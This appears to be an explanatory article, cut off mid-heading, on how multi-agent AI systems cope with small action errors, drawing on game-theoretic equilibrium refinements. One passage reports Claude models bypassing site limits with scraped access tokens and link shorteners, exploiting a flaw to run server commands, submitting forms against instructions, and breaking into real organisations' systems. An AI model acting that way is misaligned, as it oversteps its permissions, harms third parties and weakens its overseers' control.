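# Robustness of multi-agent AI systems to small unintended action errors, and how to test it

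## Action errors and the ideas from game theory needed to study them

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents, programs that choose actions to pursue a task, whose results depend on one another's behaviour. Examples include robots that share a warehouse floor and language models that divide a software project among themselves. An action error occurs when an agent does something other than what it selected, such as when a robot's gripper slips or an order goes out with an extra zero. Any agent will occasionally make such errors. A system is robust to small action errors if occasional errors leave its performance close to what it would have been without them. Much of this depends on how the other agents respond when they observe an error, because their response can limit the damage or increase it.

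Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theorists call a small unintended action error a tremble. Their tools apply to software agents only once it is clear what counts as an error.

### Selected actions and executed actions

An agent's policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is the rule by which it chooses an action based on what it has observed. A policy may prescribe one action for each situation, or it may assign a probability to each action and draw one at random. In both cases, the result is a selected action, *a*, which a motor, a network connection or intermediary software then turns into an executed action, *a′*. An action error occurs when *a′* differs from *a*, and the error rate, ε, is the probability of an error in a single action.

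*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells that receives a reward of 1 when it enters the last cell. Each step it selects succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place, and each step of delay multiplies the value of the reward by 0.9. The value *V* of being in the middle cell therefore satisfies *V* = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × *V*, which gives about 0.976, compared with 1 for an agent that never slips. From the first cell, the values are about 0.857 with slips and 0.9 without. The slips delay the reward, but moving towards it remains the best policy.

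Garrido-Merchán's model treats a failed step as a property of a slippery floor rather than as an error by the agent. This choice hardly matters when there is only one agent. It becomes important when a second agent sees the first standing still, because the second agent's best move may depend on whether the first has slipped or is refusing to give way.

Several other problems can look like action errors from outside. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent chooses to order 10 crates, but the supplier's agent ends up with an order for 100. If the shop's agent sent an order for 100, it made an action error. If it sent an order for 10 and the supplier's agent misread it, the supplier's agent made a perception error. An agent can correct a perception error by looking again, if the action left a trace. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agreeing readings from a sensor that is right 85% of the time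 justify 97% confidence. Looking again doesn't reverse an action error, such as an order for 100 crates that has already been executed.

In a misunderstanding, the purchasing agent wrongly believes that the shop needs 100 crates, so it selects 100 and sends 100. The error is in the belief, since the agent sends the order it selected. In exploration, agents that learn by trial and error often take random actions during training to find out what rewards those actions bring. A random order placed for this purpose is part of the training procedure's design. However, the supplier's agent cannot tell why the order was placed, and if it is also learning, it will adapt to the random orders as well.

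A planned deviation is a deliberate breach of an agreement. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interest. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two agents who cooperate receive 3 each, while an agent who defects against a cooperator receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. A partner who sees a single defection cannot tell whether the agent defected to get the 5 or by mistake.

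In an attack, someone deliberately chooses a wrong action, or when it happens, to do harm. Ordinary errors have probabilities, so we can average over them, but an attack requires a worst-case calculation. Garrido-Merchán compares two options that can each lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth nothing. Option A reaches the good state with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and option B reaches it with probability 0.7. At the midpoint of 0.75, A is worth 7.5 and B is worth 7. If an opponent sets A's probability, A is worth 6 and B is the better choice. Protecting a system against attackers can therefore reduce its average performance when only ordinary errors occur.

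### Three hard cases

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each one, it scores every candidate, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random. Suppose it draws a token with a probability of one in a thousand, and as a result the agent deletes a file it would nearly always have kept. Garrido-Merchán's correspondence with game theory treats the probabilities as the agent's randomised strategy and the draw as part of carrying it out, so the deletion would not count as an error. Some games require this reading. In matching pennies, where one agent wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the only stable way to play is to show heads at random half the time, so it would be odd to count every tail as an error.

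By default, then, the unlikely token is an action the model selected under a poor policy. An analyst can also legitimately treat the most probable action as the intended one and count every other draw as an error, but has to state that choice explicitly. If a model draws its most probable action 95% of the time and its tools work perfectly, its error rate per action is zero under the first convention and 5% under the second.

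Action errors can also occur in tool calls, the structured requests through which a language-model agent runs other programs. Each call names a program and supplies its input values, called arguments. Suppose an agent's written plan is to refund order 4417, but its call contains the number 4471. This is an action error because the executed action differs from the one the agent selected, and it would still be one if the software relaying the call had garbled the number. If the agent had instead misread the customer's message and planned to refund 4471, the same wrong refund would be a misunderstanding. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the agent selected, and a written plan is an imperfect record because the text a model writes before acting may not match the computation that produces the action. Without a written plan, an observer can establish that the refund was wrong but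 may be unable to tell which kind of error caused it.

An agent that works around a restriction is the hardest case to distinguish from an action error. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and queried the map's server directly.

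Claude Mythos 5 executed that query as selected. The query was "unintended" in the sense that Anthropic did not want it, whereas an action error is a departure from what the agent itself selected. Making execution follow selection more reliably, which is the natural fix for action errors, would only have made the query more certain to run.

Two other cases in the same coverage are closer to being action errors. Evaluators asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it misunderstood what a click would do and expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load, or possibly after the model closed the copy by accident. Closing the copy by accident would be an action error in the strict sense, but the model would still have selected the submission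 that followed, even though the error created the situation.

Misunderstandings can be hard to separate from other causes of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. Their false belief about the setting does not fully explain the incidents, because Anthropic also found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the setting was real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. However one divides the blame between the instructions and the models, these incidents fall outside the subject because the models carried out the actions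 they had selected.

### Rare errors and slight errors

A "small" error can be rare or slight in effect, and these two properties are largely independent. A thruster that delivers 1% too much force at every firing makes slight but constant errors. If an agent orders 100 crates instead of 10 once in 10,000 orders, its errors are rare but may be expensive. The trembles of game theory are small in the sense of rare, and they can replace the selected action with any available one, including the worst.

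The four cases of unauthorised access show that very rare failures can be severe, although they were not action errors. Each involved a break-in at a real organisation. To check for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed signs of internet access that warranted a closer review. The review found the same four incidents, roughly one in 2.3 million of the flagged transcripts, and no others as severe.

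Rare errors also accumulate. Ten agents that take 100 actions each take 1,000 actions in all. If each action independently goes wrong with probability 0.1%, the chance of a run without any error is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so about 63% of runs contain at least one error. Cutting that share to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 19,500 actions.

Whether the agents err independently matters a good deal. If the ten agents share a model and always err together, with a 0.1% chance of this in each of 100 rounds, their errors are called common-cause errors. The average is still one error per run, but about 90% of runs contain none and the rest contain ten or more. The per-action error rate alone therefore cannot distinguish this system from one whose agents err independently.

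### A joint project

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each agent, and a payoff for each agent under every combination of actions. In one example, *n* agents each decide whether to join a project or work alone. Working alone gives an agent a payoff of 3 whatever the others do. Joining gives a payoff of 4 if every agent joins and 0 if at least one works alone.

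A best response is a policy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other agents do. If all the others join, the best response is to join, which yields 4 rather than 3. If any of them stays out, the best response is to work alone, which yields 3 rather than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. The project has two equilibria in which nobody randomises: everyone joins, or everyone works alone. Universal joining gives each agent a higher payoff, and it is an equilibrium for any number of agents because best responses are defined on the assumption that the others execute exactly the actions they select.

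Now suppose each agent's action goes wrong independently with probability ε, so that an agent that selects joining sometimes works alone, and vice versa. If all the others select joining, an agent that actually joins receives 4 only when none of the other *n* − 1 makes an error, so joining yields 4(1 − ε)^(*n* − 1) on average, compared with 3 for working alone. The expected gain from selecting joining over working alone is (1 − 2ε) × (4(1 − ε)^(*n* − 1) − 3). The first factor is positive for any error rate below one half, so the agent's own errors don't change which choice is better. Joining is therefore a best response as long as the probability that all the others carry out their choice is at least three quarters.

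At an error rate of 1% per action, that condition holds for 29 agents, where the expected payoff from joining is 4 × 0.99^28 = 3.02, but fails for 30, where it is 4 × 0.99^29 = 2.99.

| Error rate per action | Largest group in which joining is a best response |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 1% | 29 |
| 0.1% | 288 |

The limit varies almost inversely with the error rate and also depends on how much one failure hurts the agents that stayed in the joint project. Garrido-Merchán's version of the stag hunt, a classic two-agent game about the risks of cooperation, has almost the same payoffs as the joint project, with 4 for succeeding together and 3 for the safe option, but it leaves an abandoned partner with 1. If the agents that stay in a failed joint project also get 1, the limit at a 1% error rate rises from 29 agents to 41.

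Adding the thirtieth agent lowers the value of joining by only 0.03, but universal joining is then no longer an equilibrium, and every agent has reason to work alone. This small drop changes behaviour abruptly because errors had already removed nearly all of the project's advantage over working alone. The calculation also assumes that agents make errors independently. If all the agents instead slip together in 1% of cases, nobody is ever left waiting for the others, and joining is worth 3.99 in a group of any size.

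For any fixed number of agents, joining is a best response again if the error rate is low enough. The outcome in which every agent joins therefore passes a test in which independent errors become vanishingly rare, as in the definition of trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. It can still fail at the error rate of a real system.

In a repeated game, agents play the same game round after round, and their policies can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose five agents each join the project until someone stays out, then work alone forever. If each agent acts once per round with a 1% error rate, at least one agent slips in 4.9% of rounds, so the project lasts about 20 rounds on average. The direct loss from the slip that ends it is what the group would lose if the other agents carried on as before. The agent that slipped receives 3 instead of 4 and the other four receive nothing instead of 4,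 a total loss of 17. The reaction loss is the further loss caused by the others' response. Had they carried on, each agent could have expected about 3.83 per round, allowing for future slips. Working alone yields 3, so the group loses about 4.2 in every later round, and after five rounds the reaction loss exceeds the direct loss. No single agent can gain by joining again, because working alone is the best response when the other four work alone.

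## Perturbed games and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium

When 30 agents face the joint project, everyone joining is an equilibrium if errors are rare enough, but not at an error rate of 1%. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, game theory's standard way of allowing for small errors, covers only what happens when errors are rare enough. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, introduced it in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). How much we can learn from it about a real system depends on the details of the definition.

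### Selten's construction

Selten gives every action a minimum probability, η, greater than zero. An agent's minimums must add up to less than 1 so that the agent still has some choice. A perturbed game is a copy of the original game in which agents may use only policies that respect these minimums.

The minimums are another way of describing slips. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) gives a formula for them. If an agent selects action *c* with probability *b*(*c*), it executes *c* with probability (1 − *m*) × *b*(*c*) + η(*c*), where η(*c*) is the minimum for *c* and *m* is the sum of the agent's minimums. An agent that selects *c* outright executes it with probability 1 − *m* + η(*c*). With a minimum of 1% for each action, the error rate is therefore 1% with two actions and 2% with three. The formula assumes that the probability of slipping into a particular wrong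 action doesn't depend on which action the agent selected.

Each perturbed game has at least one Nash equilibrium, in which every agent plays each action that is not a best response with exactly its minimum probability. If these equilibria approach some set of policies in the original game as the minimums shrink towards zero, those policies form a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, provided the agents remember what they knew and did earlier. The proof relies mainly on the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so some sequence of equilibria of the perturbed games must converge.

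*Refinements of Perfect Equilibria* (Kim, 2014) gives both the original test and an equivalent one that is easier to apply by hand. The second test uses a sequence of policies that approach the equilibrium and give every action positive probability. The equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some such sequence, each agent's equilibrium policy is a best response to the others' policies at every step.

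### Empty threats and off-path situations

Selten wanted to repair a weakness of Nash equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg's survey *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* illustrates this weakness with a small game that we can recast as a negotiation. A buyer's agent either keeps its current contract, which gives the buyer 2 and the seller 5, or reopens it. If it reopens the contract, the seller's agent either accepts new terms, which give the buyer 4 and the seller 1, or cancels the deal, which leaves both with 0.

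In one Nash equilibrium, the buyer keeps the contract because the seller would cancel if the buyer reopened it. The threat is empty, since a seller faced with a reopened contract would get 1 by accepting and 0 by cancelling. It is still consistent with Nash equilibrium because a reopened contract is off-path. It occurs with probability zero, so planning to cancel does not lower the seller's expected payoff.

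Suppose instead that each agent errs in 1% of its actions. The buyer now sometimes reopens the contract by mistake, so planning to cancel lowers the seller's average payoff by about 0.01. Even this small loss makes accepting the seller's only best response. The buyer then expects 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 from reopening, compared with 2 from keeping the contract, and reopens deliberately. The same is true of any smaller error rate above zero, so the equilibrium with the threat is not trembling-hand perfect.

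Selten had proposed a simpler remedy in 1965, requiring an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that can be treated as a game in itself. This works for the negotiation above. It fails if the buyer has two ways of reopening, worth 5 and 4 to it if the seller accepts, and the seller cannot tell which one the buyer used. The seller's decision then no longer forms a subgame, because the seller doesn't know which of two positions it is in, so the condition does not rule out the empty threat. Trembles still rule it out, because accepting gives the seller 1 and cancelling gives it 0 whichever way the buyer slipped. In the 1975 paper, Selten conceded that the earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature and renamed the older condition subgame perfection.

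Hillas and Kohlberg trace a long-standing objection to this kind of reasoning through work by Basu, Reny and others. The objection is that once an agent makes a move no rational agent would make, we have no reason to expect it to act rationally afterwards. Trembling-hand models answer this by assuming that slips at different points are independent, so a surprising move carries no information about later ones. Whether slips in software are independent is an empirical question. A reopened contract may be a one-off slip, or it may come from a bug that will reopen the contract again tomorrow, and the seller's best response could differ between the two.

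### Weakly dominated strategies

A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-by-two example in which both agents always receive the same payoff.

| | Column agent plays *c* | Column agent plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays *a* | 1 | 0 |
| Row agent plays *b* | 1 | 1 |

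Three of the four outcomes, (*a*, *c*), (*b*, *c*) and (*b*, *d*), are Nash equilibria, and all three pay 1. If the column agent means to play *c* but plays *d* by mistake 1% of the time, action *a* is worth 0.99 to the row agent and *b* is worth 1.00, which rules out (*a*, *c*). The same calculation with the roles exchanged rules out (*b*, *d*). Only (*b*, *c*) is trembling-hand perfect, because each of its two actions pays 1 whatever the other agent does.

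In a game where each agent chooses its whole strategy at once, no perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy. Trembles give every combination of the other agents' actions positive probability, including the combination in which the weakly dominated strategy does worse, so that strategy can never be a best response. Hillas and Kohlberg report that, for two agents, the perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria without weakly dominated strategies.

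With three or more agents the converse fails, so an equilibrium without weakly dominated actions may still not be trembling-hand perfect. Suppose two helper agents each have an action that is always best for them, and a third agent chooses between two plans. Plan X succeeds unless both helpers slip, and plan Y succeeds if both slip or neither does. Success is worth 1 under either plan, and both plans succeed without errors, so choosing Y is an equilibrium. Y is not weakly dominated, because it is the better plan if both helpers slip. But with independent errors of 1% per action, X succeeds with probability 0.9999 and Y with probability 0.9802. X remains better as both errors become rarer, because double slips become rarer much faster than single ones, so the equilibrium with Y is not trembling-hand perfect.

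That result depends on the helpers making errors independently. If they run on the same model and always slip in the same 1% of cases, X succeeds with probability 0.99 and Y always succeeds. Selten's definition cannot represent errors with a common cause, because each agent in a perturbed game trembles separately. It can therefore rule out the better plan when agents share a model.

### Errors in single decisions and errors in whole plans

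In a game with several moves, a tremble can mean that an agent may slip at each decision point, or that it may pick the wrong plan for the entire game at the outset. Selten chose the first meaning and represented it with the agent normal form, which treats each decision point as controlled by a separate agent with the original agent's payoffs. Applying the definition to whole strategies gives a different concept, normal-form perfection, and the link with weak dominance applies to this second concept.

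Blume and Meier show how far the two can diverge. An agent can hand a simple choice to a colleague or keep it and choose a moment later. Either way, both get a payoff of 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. If slips can occur at each decision point, with probability 2% for the agent and 1% for the colleague, handing over has an expected payoff of 0.99 and keeping the choice has one of 0.98, so delegation is sensible. But when whole plans are compared, "keep the choice and then choose correctly" gives 1 for certain, while handing over gives 1 only if the colleague chooses correctly. Handing over is therefore weakly dominated, and normal-form perfection rules it out.

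Some game theorists consider it a fault that Selten's version has each agent account for its own future slips. Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) keeps the step-by-step analysis but has each agent ignore those slips, and Jean-François Mertens considered it far superior to the original. Blume and Meier show its drawback with a one-agent example. The agent can take a payoff of 1 immediately, or move on to a second decision where the right choice gives 1 and the wrong one gives 0. Quasi-perfection allows the agent to move on, even though this risks an error and cannot improve its payoff. Blume and Meier's own compromise has each agent treat its future slips as possible but infinitely less likely than everyone else's, which cannot be true for two agents at once.

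According to Hillas and Kohlberg, whether an agent should account for its own trembles depends on what trembles represent. The agent can reasonably ignore its own if trembles stand for slight doubt about what others will do, but not if they stand for real mistakes. Action errors are real mistakes with measurable rates, so the appropriate version for AI agents is the one that models slips at each decision point, and a policy of delegating to a more reliable colleague shouldn't count as a defect.

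A voting game devised by Mertens shows that no definition of equilibrium can both exclude weakly dominated strategies and guarantee perfection in Selten's sense in every game. Two agents agree on the right decision and vote on which of them should make it. In the only equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies, each votes for itself. In every equilibrium that is perfect in Selten's sense, at least one votes for the other, because at least one is at least as likely to slip as the other.

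These conflicts arise only when payoffs tie exactly. Pimienta and Shen prove in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria are the same in generic games, roughly those without such ties. This result is less reassuring for AI systems because designers often score tasks as 1 for success and 0 for failure, which creates many ties.

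### Exploration noise as a tremble

Learning agents usually explore less and less during training. Garrido-Merchán interprets this schedule as Selten's sequence of trembles. An agent that explores at a 1% rate in the two-by-two game finds that *a* yields 0.99 and *b* yields 1.00, so it should move away from *a*. The same would be true of an agent whose hardware occasionally executes the wrong action. On this interpretation, learning with exploration tends to eliminate the equilibria that trembling-hand perfection rejects.

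Garrido-Merchán classes the link as a structural analogy, the weakest of the monograph's three grades of correspondence, and there are good reasons for caution. An agent that never stops exploring faces the game perturbed at its actual exploration rate, and that game may have different equilibria from the limit. If exploration dies away, the row agent gets less and less new evidence against *a*. Suppose the column agent explores by playing *d* with probability 1/*t* in round *t*. Over 10,000 rounds it plays *d* only about ten times, mostly near the start. The row agent may have too few failures to learn from, particularly if its learning rule gives more weight to recent rewards.

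Exploration also ends when training does, whereas action errors continue in use. An agent trained with 5% exploration and deployed with errors in 0.1% of actions was trained for a different perturbed game from the one it will play. The relative likelihood of different errors also matters. Uniform exploration, the common method, makes every alternative action equally likely. Other methods make actions with lower payoffs rarer, and assuming that errors follow this pattern leads to a stricter refinement called proper equilibrium.

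### Vanishing and fixed error rates

An equilibrium that survives vanishing trembles may not be robust in practice, because the definition accepts any positive threshold for the error rate, however low. In the joint project with 1,000 agents, universal joining is still trembling-hand perfect, but joining remains a best response only while the error rate stays below about 0.029% per action. Universal joining would therefore collapse at error rates that many engineers would consider excellent.

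The inference also fails in the other direction. In Garrido-Merchán's example, playing *a* instead of *b* lowers the payoff by 0.01 at a 1% error rate, which may be too little to matter. The equilibrium that trembles eliminate can even be much better for everyone, as in the following game, where the first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
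| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Down and Right together form a Nash equilibrium that pays each agent 2, but it is not trembling-hand perfect. If the column agent slips to Left 1% of the time, Up gives the row agent 1.99 and Down gives it 1.98. The column agent likewise does better with Left if the row agent sometimes slips to Up, so the only perfect equilibrium is Up and Left, which pays each agent 1. Yet if both agents intend to play Down and Right and each slips 1% of the time, they earn 1.98 each.

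Whether the failure matters here depends on who controls the agents. A single operator can fix both policies and accept that an agent could gain 0.01 by switching. If the agents belong to different owners, or keep learning after deployment, that gain gives each of them a reason to switch, and together they could lose nearly half of their payoff. The refinement is best understood as a test of incentives, not a measure of how much the errors themselves reduce performance.

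When a system's error rate is known, the relevant equilibria are therefore those of the perturbed game at that rate. The analyst sets each minimum probability to the measured frequency of the corresponding error and keeps it fixed instead of taking it to zero. For the joint project with 30 agents and 1% errors, this correctly shows that everyone working alone is an equilibrium and everyone joining is not. The limit is still useful when the rate is unknown but certainly tiny, or for finding plans that depend on a situation never arising.

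Analysing the game at a fixed error rate makes the result sensitive to how accurately that rate is measured. The critical rate for 30 agents is about 0.99%, so an estimate of "around 1%" is too imprecise to show whether joining is stable. It is better then to solve the game across the plausible range of rates and report how much an agent could gain by switching at each one. The size of the gain matters because gains of 0.01 and 3 both violate equilibrium but call for very different responses.

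### One favourable sequence of trembles

Selten's test does not require an equilibrium to be robust to every kind of error, even in the limit. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* states that there must be at least one model of low-probability errors with an equilibrium close to the original. Kim objects that this lets an analyst pick a sequence of trembles that supports the equilibrium and ignore those that don't.

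Suppose a courier agent does best by delivering to dock A but occasionally goes to dock B or dock C by mistake. A second agent waits at either B or C and can rescue a parcel that arrives at its dock, so it should wait where mistakes are more common. The definition of trembling-hand perfect equilibrium lets us assume that either mistake is the more common one, so waiting at B and waiting at C are each part of such an equilibrium. An operator therefore can't use the concept to decide where to station the second agent.

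Okada (1981), in *On stability of perfect equilibrium points*, responded with a stronger requirement. An equilibrium is strictly perfect if, for every sequence of minimum probabilities that shrinks to zero, the perturbed games have equilibria that approach it. Neither waiting place satisfies this, nor does any random mixture of the two, so the delivery problem has no strictly perfect equilibrium. Selten's concept always gives an answer, but sometimes that answer depends on a convenient assumption. When no strictly perfect equilibrium exists, the operator learns that they need to find out which errors are more common.

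*Continuity and Equilibrium Stability* (Aliprantis and Topolyan, 2009) lists three conditions from Okada, any one of which makes an equilibrium strictly perfect: it is the only equilibrium in the game, it uses every action with positive probability, or each agent would lose by any change of policy. The paper adds a fourth sufficient condition, that no agent's set of best responses changes when the others' behaviour shifts slightly. Universal joining meets the third and fourth conditions, so it is strictly perfect even for 1,000 agents. Strict perfection addresses the choice of error model but not the problem of fixed error rates. Robustness at a fixed rate depends on how far the others' behaviour can shift before an agent's best responses change.

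Strict perfection also lets agents adjust their policies to the errors. In matching pennies, where each agent should show heads half the time, an agent whose errors favour heads can select heads slightly less often so that it still shows heads half the time. Kim discusses a stronger concept, Elon Kohlberg's true perfection, which requires the original policy to be a best response to every nearby pattern of play. The equilibrium of matching pennies fails this test because an even mixture is no longer a best response to an opponent that shows heads 51% of the time. True perfection is arguably the more relevant standard for agents whose policies are fixed before anyone has measured their error rates, though even fewer games have an equilibrium that meets it.

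### Trembles that help coordination

Errors can also remove a bad equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) studies a stag hunt between two agents. Each agent prepares for stag or hare, receives a noisy signal of the other's preparation, and then either goes ahead or asks to start again. The hunt takes place only if both go ahead, and each restart reduces the value of the eventual payoff. In one numerical example, each agent gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2.9 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter 0.1. Hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either.

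Suppose both agents normally hunt hare, but one of them prepares for stag and goes ahead by mistake in 1% of rounds. The other can try to exploit this by preparing for stag every time, going ahead only when the signal indicates that its partner has done the same, and restarting otherwise. If signals are 99% accurate and a restart costs 1% of the payoff, this strategy is worth about 1.37, compared with 2.90 from hunting hare, because the wait is long and half of the signals that indicate stag are false. At 99.9% accuracy and a restart cost of 0.1%, the same strategy is worth about 3.35, so hunting hare is no longer a best response.

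Kuhle proves the general version for fixed error rates. At any such rate, mutual hare hunting stops being an equilibrium once signals are accurate enough and the payoff lost by restarting is small enough. Mutual stag hunting survives errors towards hare up to a threshold, about 26% with these payoffs. If the errors instead vanished while signal accuracy and the loss from restarting stayed the same, waiting for an error would never be worthwhile and hunting hare would remain stable.

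The result depends on errors that cover two steps. An agent that accidentally prepared for stag among hare hunters would want to restart, since going ahead would probably earn it 0.1. In Kuhle's model, an agent that trembles prepares wrongly and then also goes ahead. If errors at the two steps were independent, each with a probability of 1%, both would occur together once in 10,000 rounds, and Kuhle's bound would guarantee the result only if signal errors and restart costs were both below roughly one in 60,000. The result also depends on each agent being able to refuse to go ahead. If either agent can force the hunt at no cost, the waiting strategy no longer protects the agent using it, and the equilibrium with hare returns. A protocol that requires both agents to confirm a joint action can therefore have better equilibria than one in which either agent can commit them both.

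### Errors that make other actions impossible

Selten's existence theorem assumes that each agent's options stay the same whatever the others do. Agents that share a budget violate this assumption. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (Fixary, Castera and Laraki, 2026) studies agents that divide limited time among joint projects. An arrangement is stable if no member of a project gains by spending less time on it and no project's members would all gain by together spending more time on it within their limits.

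In one of their examples, an agent divides one unit of time between a useful project with one partner and a harmful project with another. The only stable arrangement puts the whole unit into the useful project. If a tremble puts a little time into the harmful project, the agent no longer has a full unit left for the useful one, so the intended action is not feasible. Under a direct translation of Selten's idea, this game therefore has no trembling-hand equilibrium. Allowing intended actions that exceed the available time doesn't guarantee that one exists either. If both projects are useful, each pair wants all the time that the other project leaves free, and under small errors these two amounts add up to more than one unit.

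Fixary and colleagues restore the existence of stable arrangements in two ways. The first judges possible changes against the budget without errors, which works if each member's payoff from a project either always rises or always falls as the project's time increases. The second perturbs the constraints so that every project receives at least a small amount of time and every agent leaves a small part of its budget unspent. Stable arrangements then exist under fairly mild conditions on the payoffs. For software agents that share a budget of money or computing time, the second approach corresponds to holding back a reserve so that one agent's mistaken spending doesn't make another agent's planned action impossible.

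## How assumptions about likely errors change the predicted outcome

Selten's definition does not specify which wrong actions are more likely, so it does not determine where the second agent should wait in the courier example. Game theorists have since proposed more specific assumptions about how often each error occurs, whose errors an agent takes into account, and how many agents can err at once. These assumptions can lead to different predictions for the same game.

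### Costlier errors are rarer

In *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), Roger Myerson assumed that agents are less likely to make a mistake the more it lowers their expected payoff. To define a proper equilibrium, he started with policies that give every action a positive probability. Whenever one action gives an agent a strictly lower expected payoff than another, the agent must play the worse action at most δ times as often as the better one, where δ is a small positive number. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such policies as δ goes to zero. Every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, but some trembling-hand perfect equilibria are not proper.

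Suppose two agents share a machine, and each can run a job, wait or reset the machine. They always receive the same payoff: 1 if both run jobs, 0 if at least one waits and neither resets, −12 if one resets while the other is running a job, and −10 for any other reset. Both waiting is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches to running a job alone still gets 0.

Suppose an agent that means to wait runs a job by mistake 1% of the time and resets the machine by mistake another 1% of the time. Its partner's expected payoff is then −0.10 from waiting and 0.01 − 0.12 = −0.11 from running a job. Waiting is the best response, and it remains so if both errors become rarer at the same rate, so the outcome in which both agents wait is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. It is not a proper equilibrium, which requires more harmful mistakes to be far rarer than less harmful ones. When the partner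 waits, running a job by mistake loses nothing, while resetting the machine loses 10, so resets must be far rarer than mistaken jobs. Running a job then becomes the better choice, and the predicted outcome is that both agents run jobs.

The prediction depends on whether stray resets are more or less than half as common as stray jobs, and in real systems that ratio depends on what causes the errors. An agent that double-checks dangerous commands will probably make fewer damaging errors, as Myerson assumed. But a fault that garbles commands in transmission is unlikely to depend on how much damage the garbled command will do.

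### Errors that depend on the size of the loss

Properness requires costlier errors to be rarer but doesn't specify by how much at any real error rate. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, supplied a quantitative version. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent plays better actions more often without always playing the best one, and correctly anticipates that the others do the same. The most common version uses the logit formula, in which the probability of action *a* is

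π(*a*) = exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ_*b* exp(λ*u*(*b*)).

Here *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a* given the others' actual behaviour, including errors, and the sum covers all of the agent's actions. The precision λ determines how strongly payoffs affect behaviour. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows without limit, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. At λ = 4.6, an action whose expected payoff is 1 below the best is about 1/100 as likely as the best action, and one that is 2 below is about 1/10,000 as likely. An action that is only 0.01 below is almost as likely as the best one. These figures depend on the payoff units, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

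Errors that depend on payoffs can reinforce one another. In the joint project with two agents, joining pays 4 if both join and 0 otherwise, and working alone pays 3. If each agent joins with probability *q*, the logit formula requires *q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4*q* − 3))), where λ is the precision. At λ = 4.6, an agent with a perfectly reliable partner would fail to join 1.0% of the time. Because the partner also errs, joining is worth slightly less, and each agent fails to join 1.25% of the time. Below a precision of about 3.6, this feedback eliminates the equilibrium in which both usually join. Just before it disappears, each agent fails to join about 7.5% of the time. With errors that don't depend on payoffs, joining remains a best response until the error rate reaches 25%.

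McKelvey and Palfrey also showed that the logit version selects one Nash equilibrium in generic games. As *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes, one continuous path of solutions starts from uniformly random play at λ = 0 and leads to a single Nash equilibrium as λ grows. In the joint project, the path leads to working alone, because against a partner that joins half the time, joining is worth 2 and working alone is worth 3.

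As Garrido-Merchán points out, the logit formula is the softmax rule that many learning agents use to turn estimated payoffs into action probabilities, with λ equal to 1 divided by the temperature setting. It is less closely connected to action errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that the randomness may represent an agent's miscalculation of its payoffs, or parts of its payoffs that the analyst left out. In either case the agent carries out the action it selected. The formula models action errors only if the chance of a slip between selection and execution happens to depend on payoffs in the way the formula specifies.

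The formula's predictions also depend on how the analyst lists the actions. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) states the underlying assumption that each action's payoff receives an independent random disturbance drawn from the Gumbel distribution. Suppose an agent can send a file to the right address or to a wrong one, and sending it to the wrong one causes a loss of 1. At λ = 4.6, the agent errs 1% of the time. If the analyst instead lists ten wrong addresses separately, each with a loss of 1, the predicted error rate rises to 9%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The paper proposes a more general concept that doesn't require the disturbances to be independent and identically distributed.

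### Allowing only for other agents' errors

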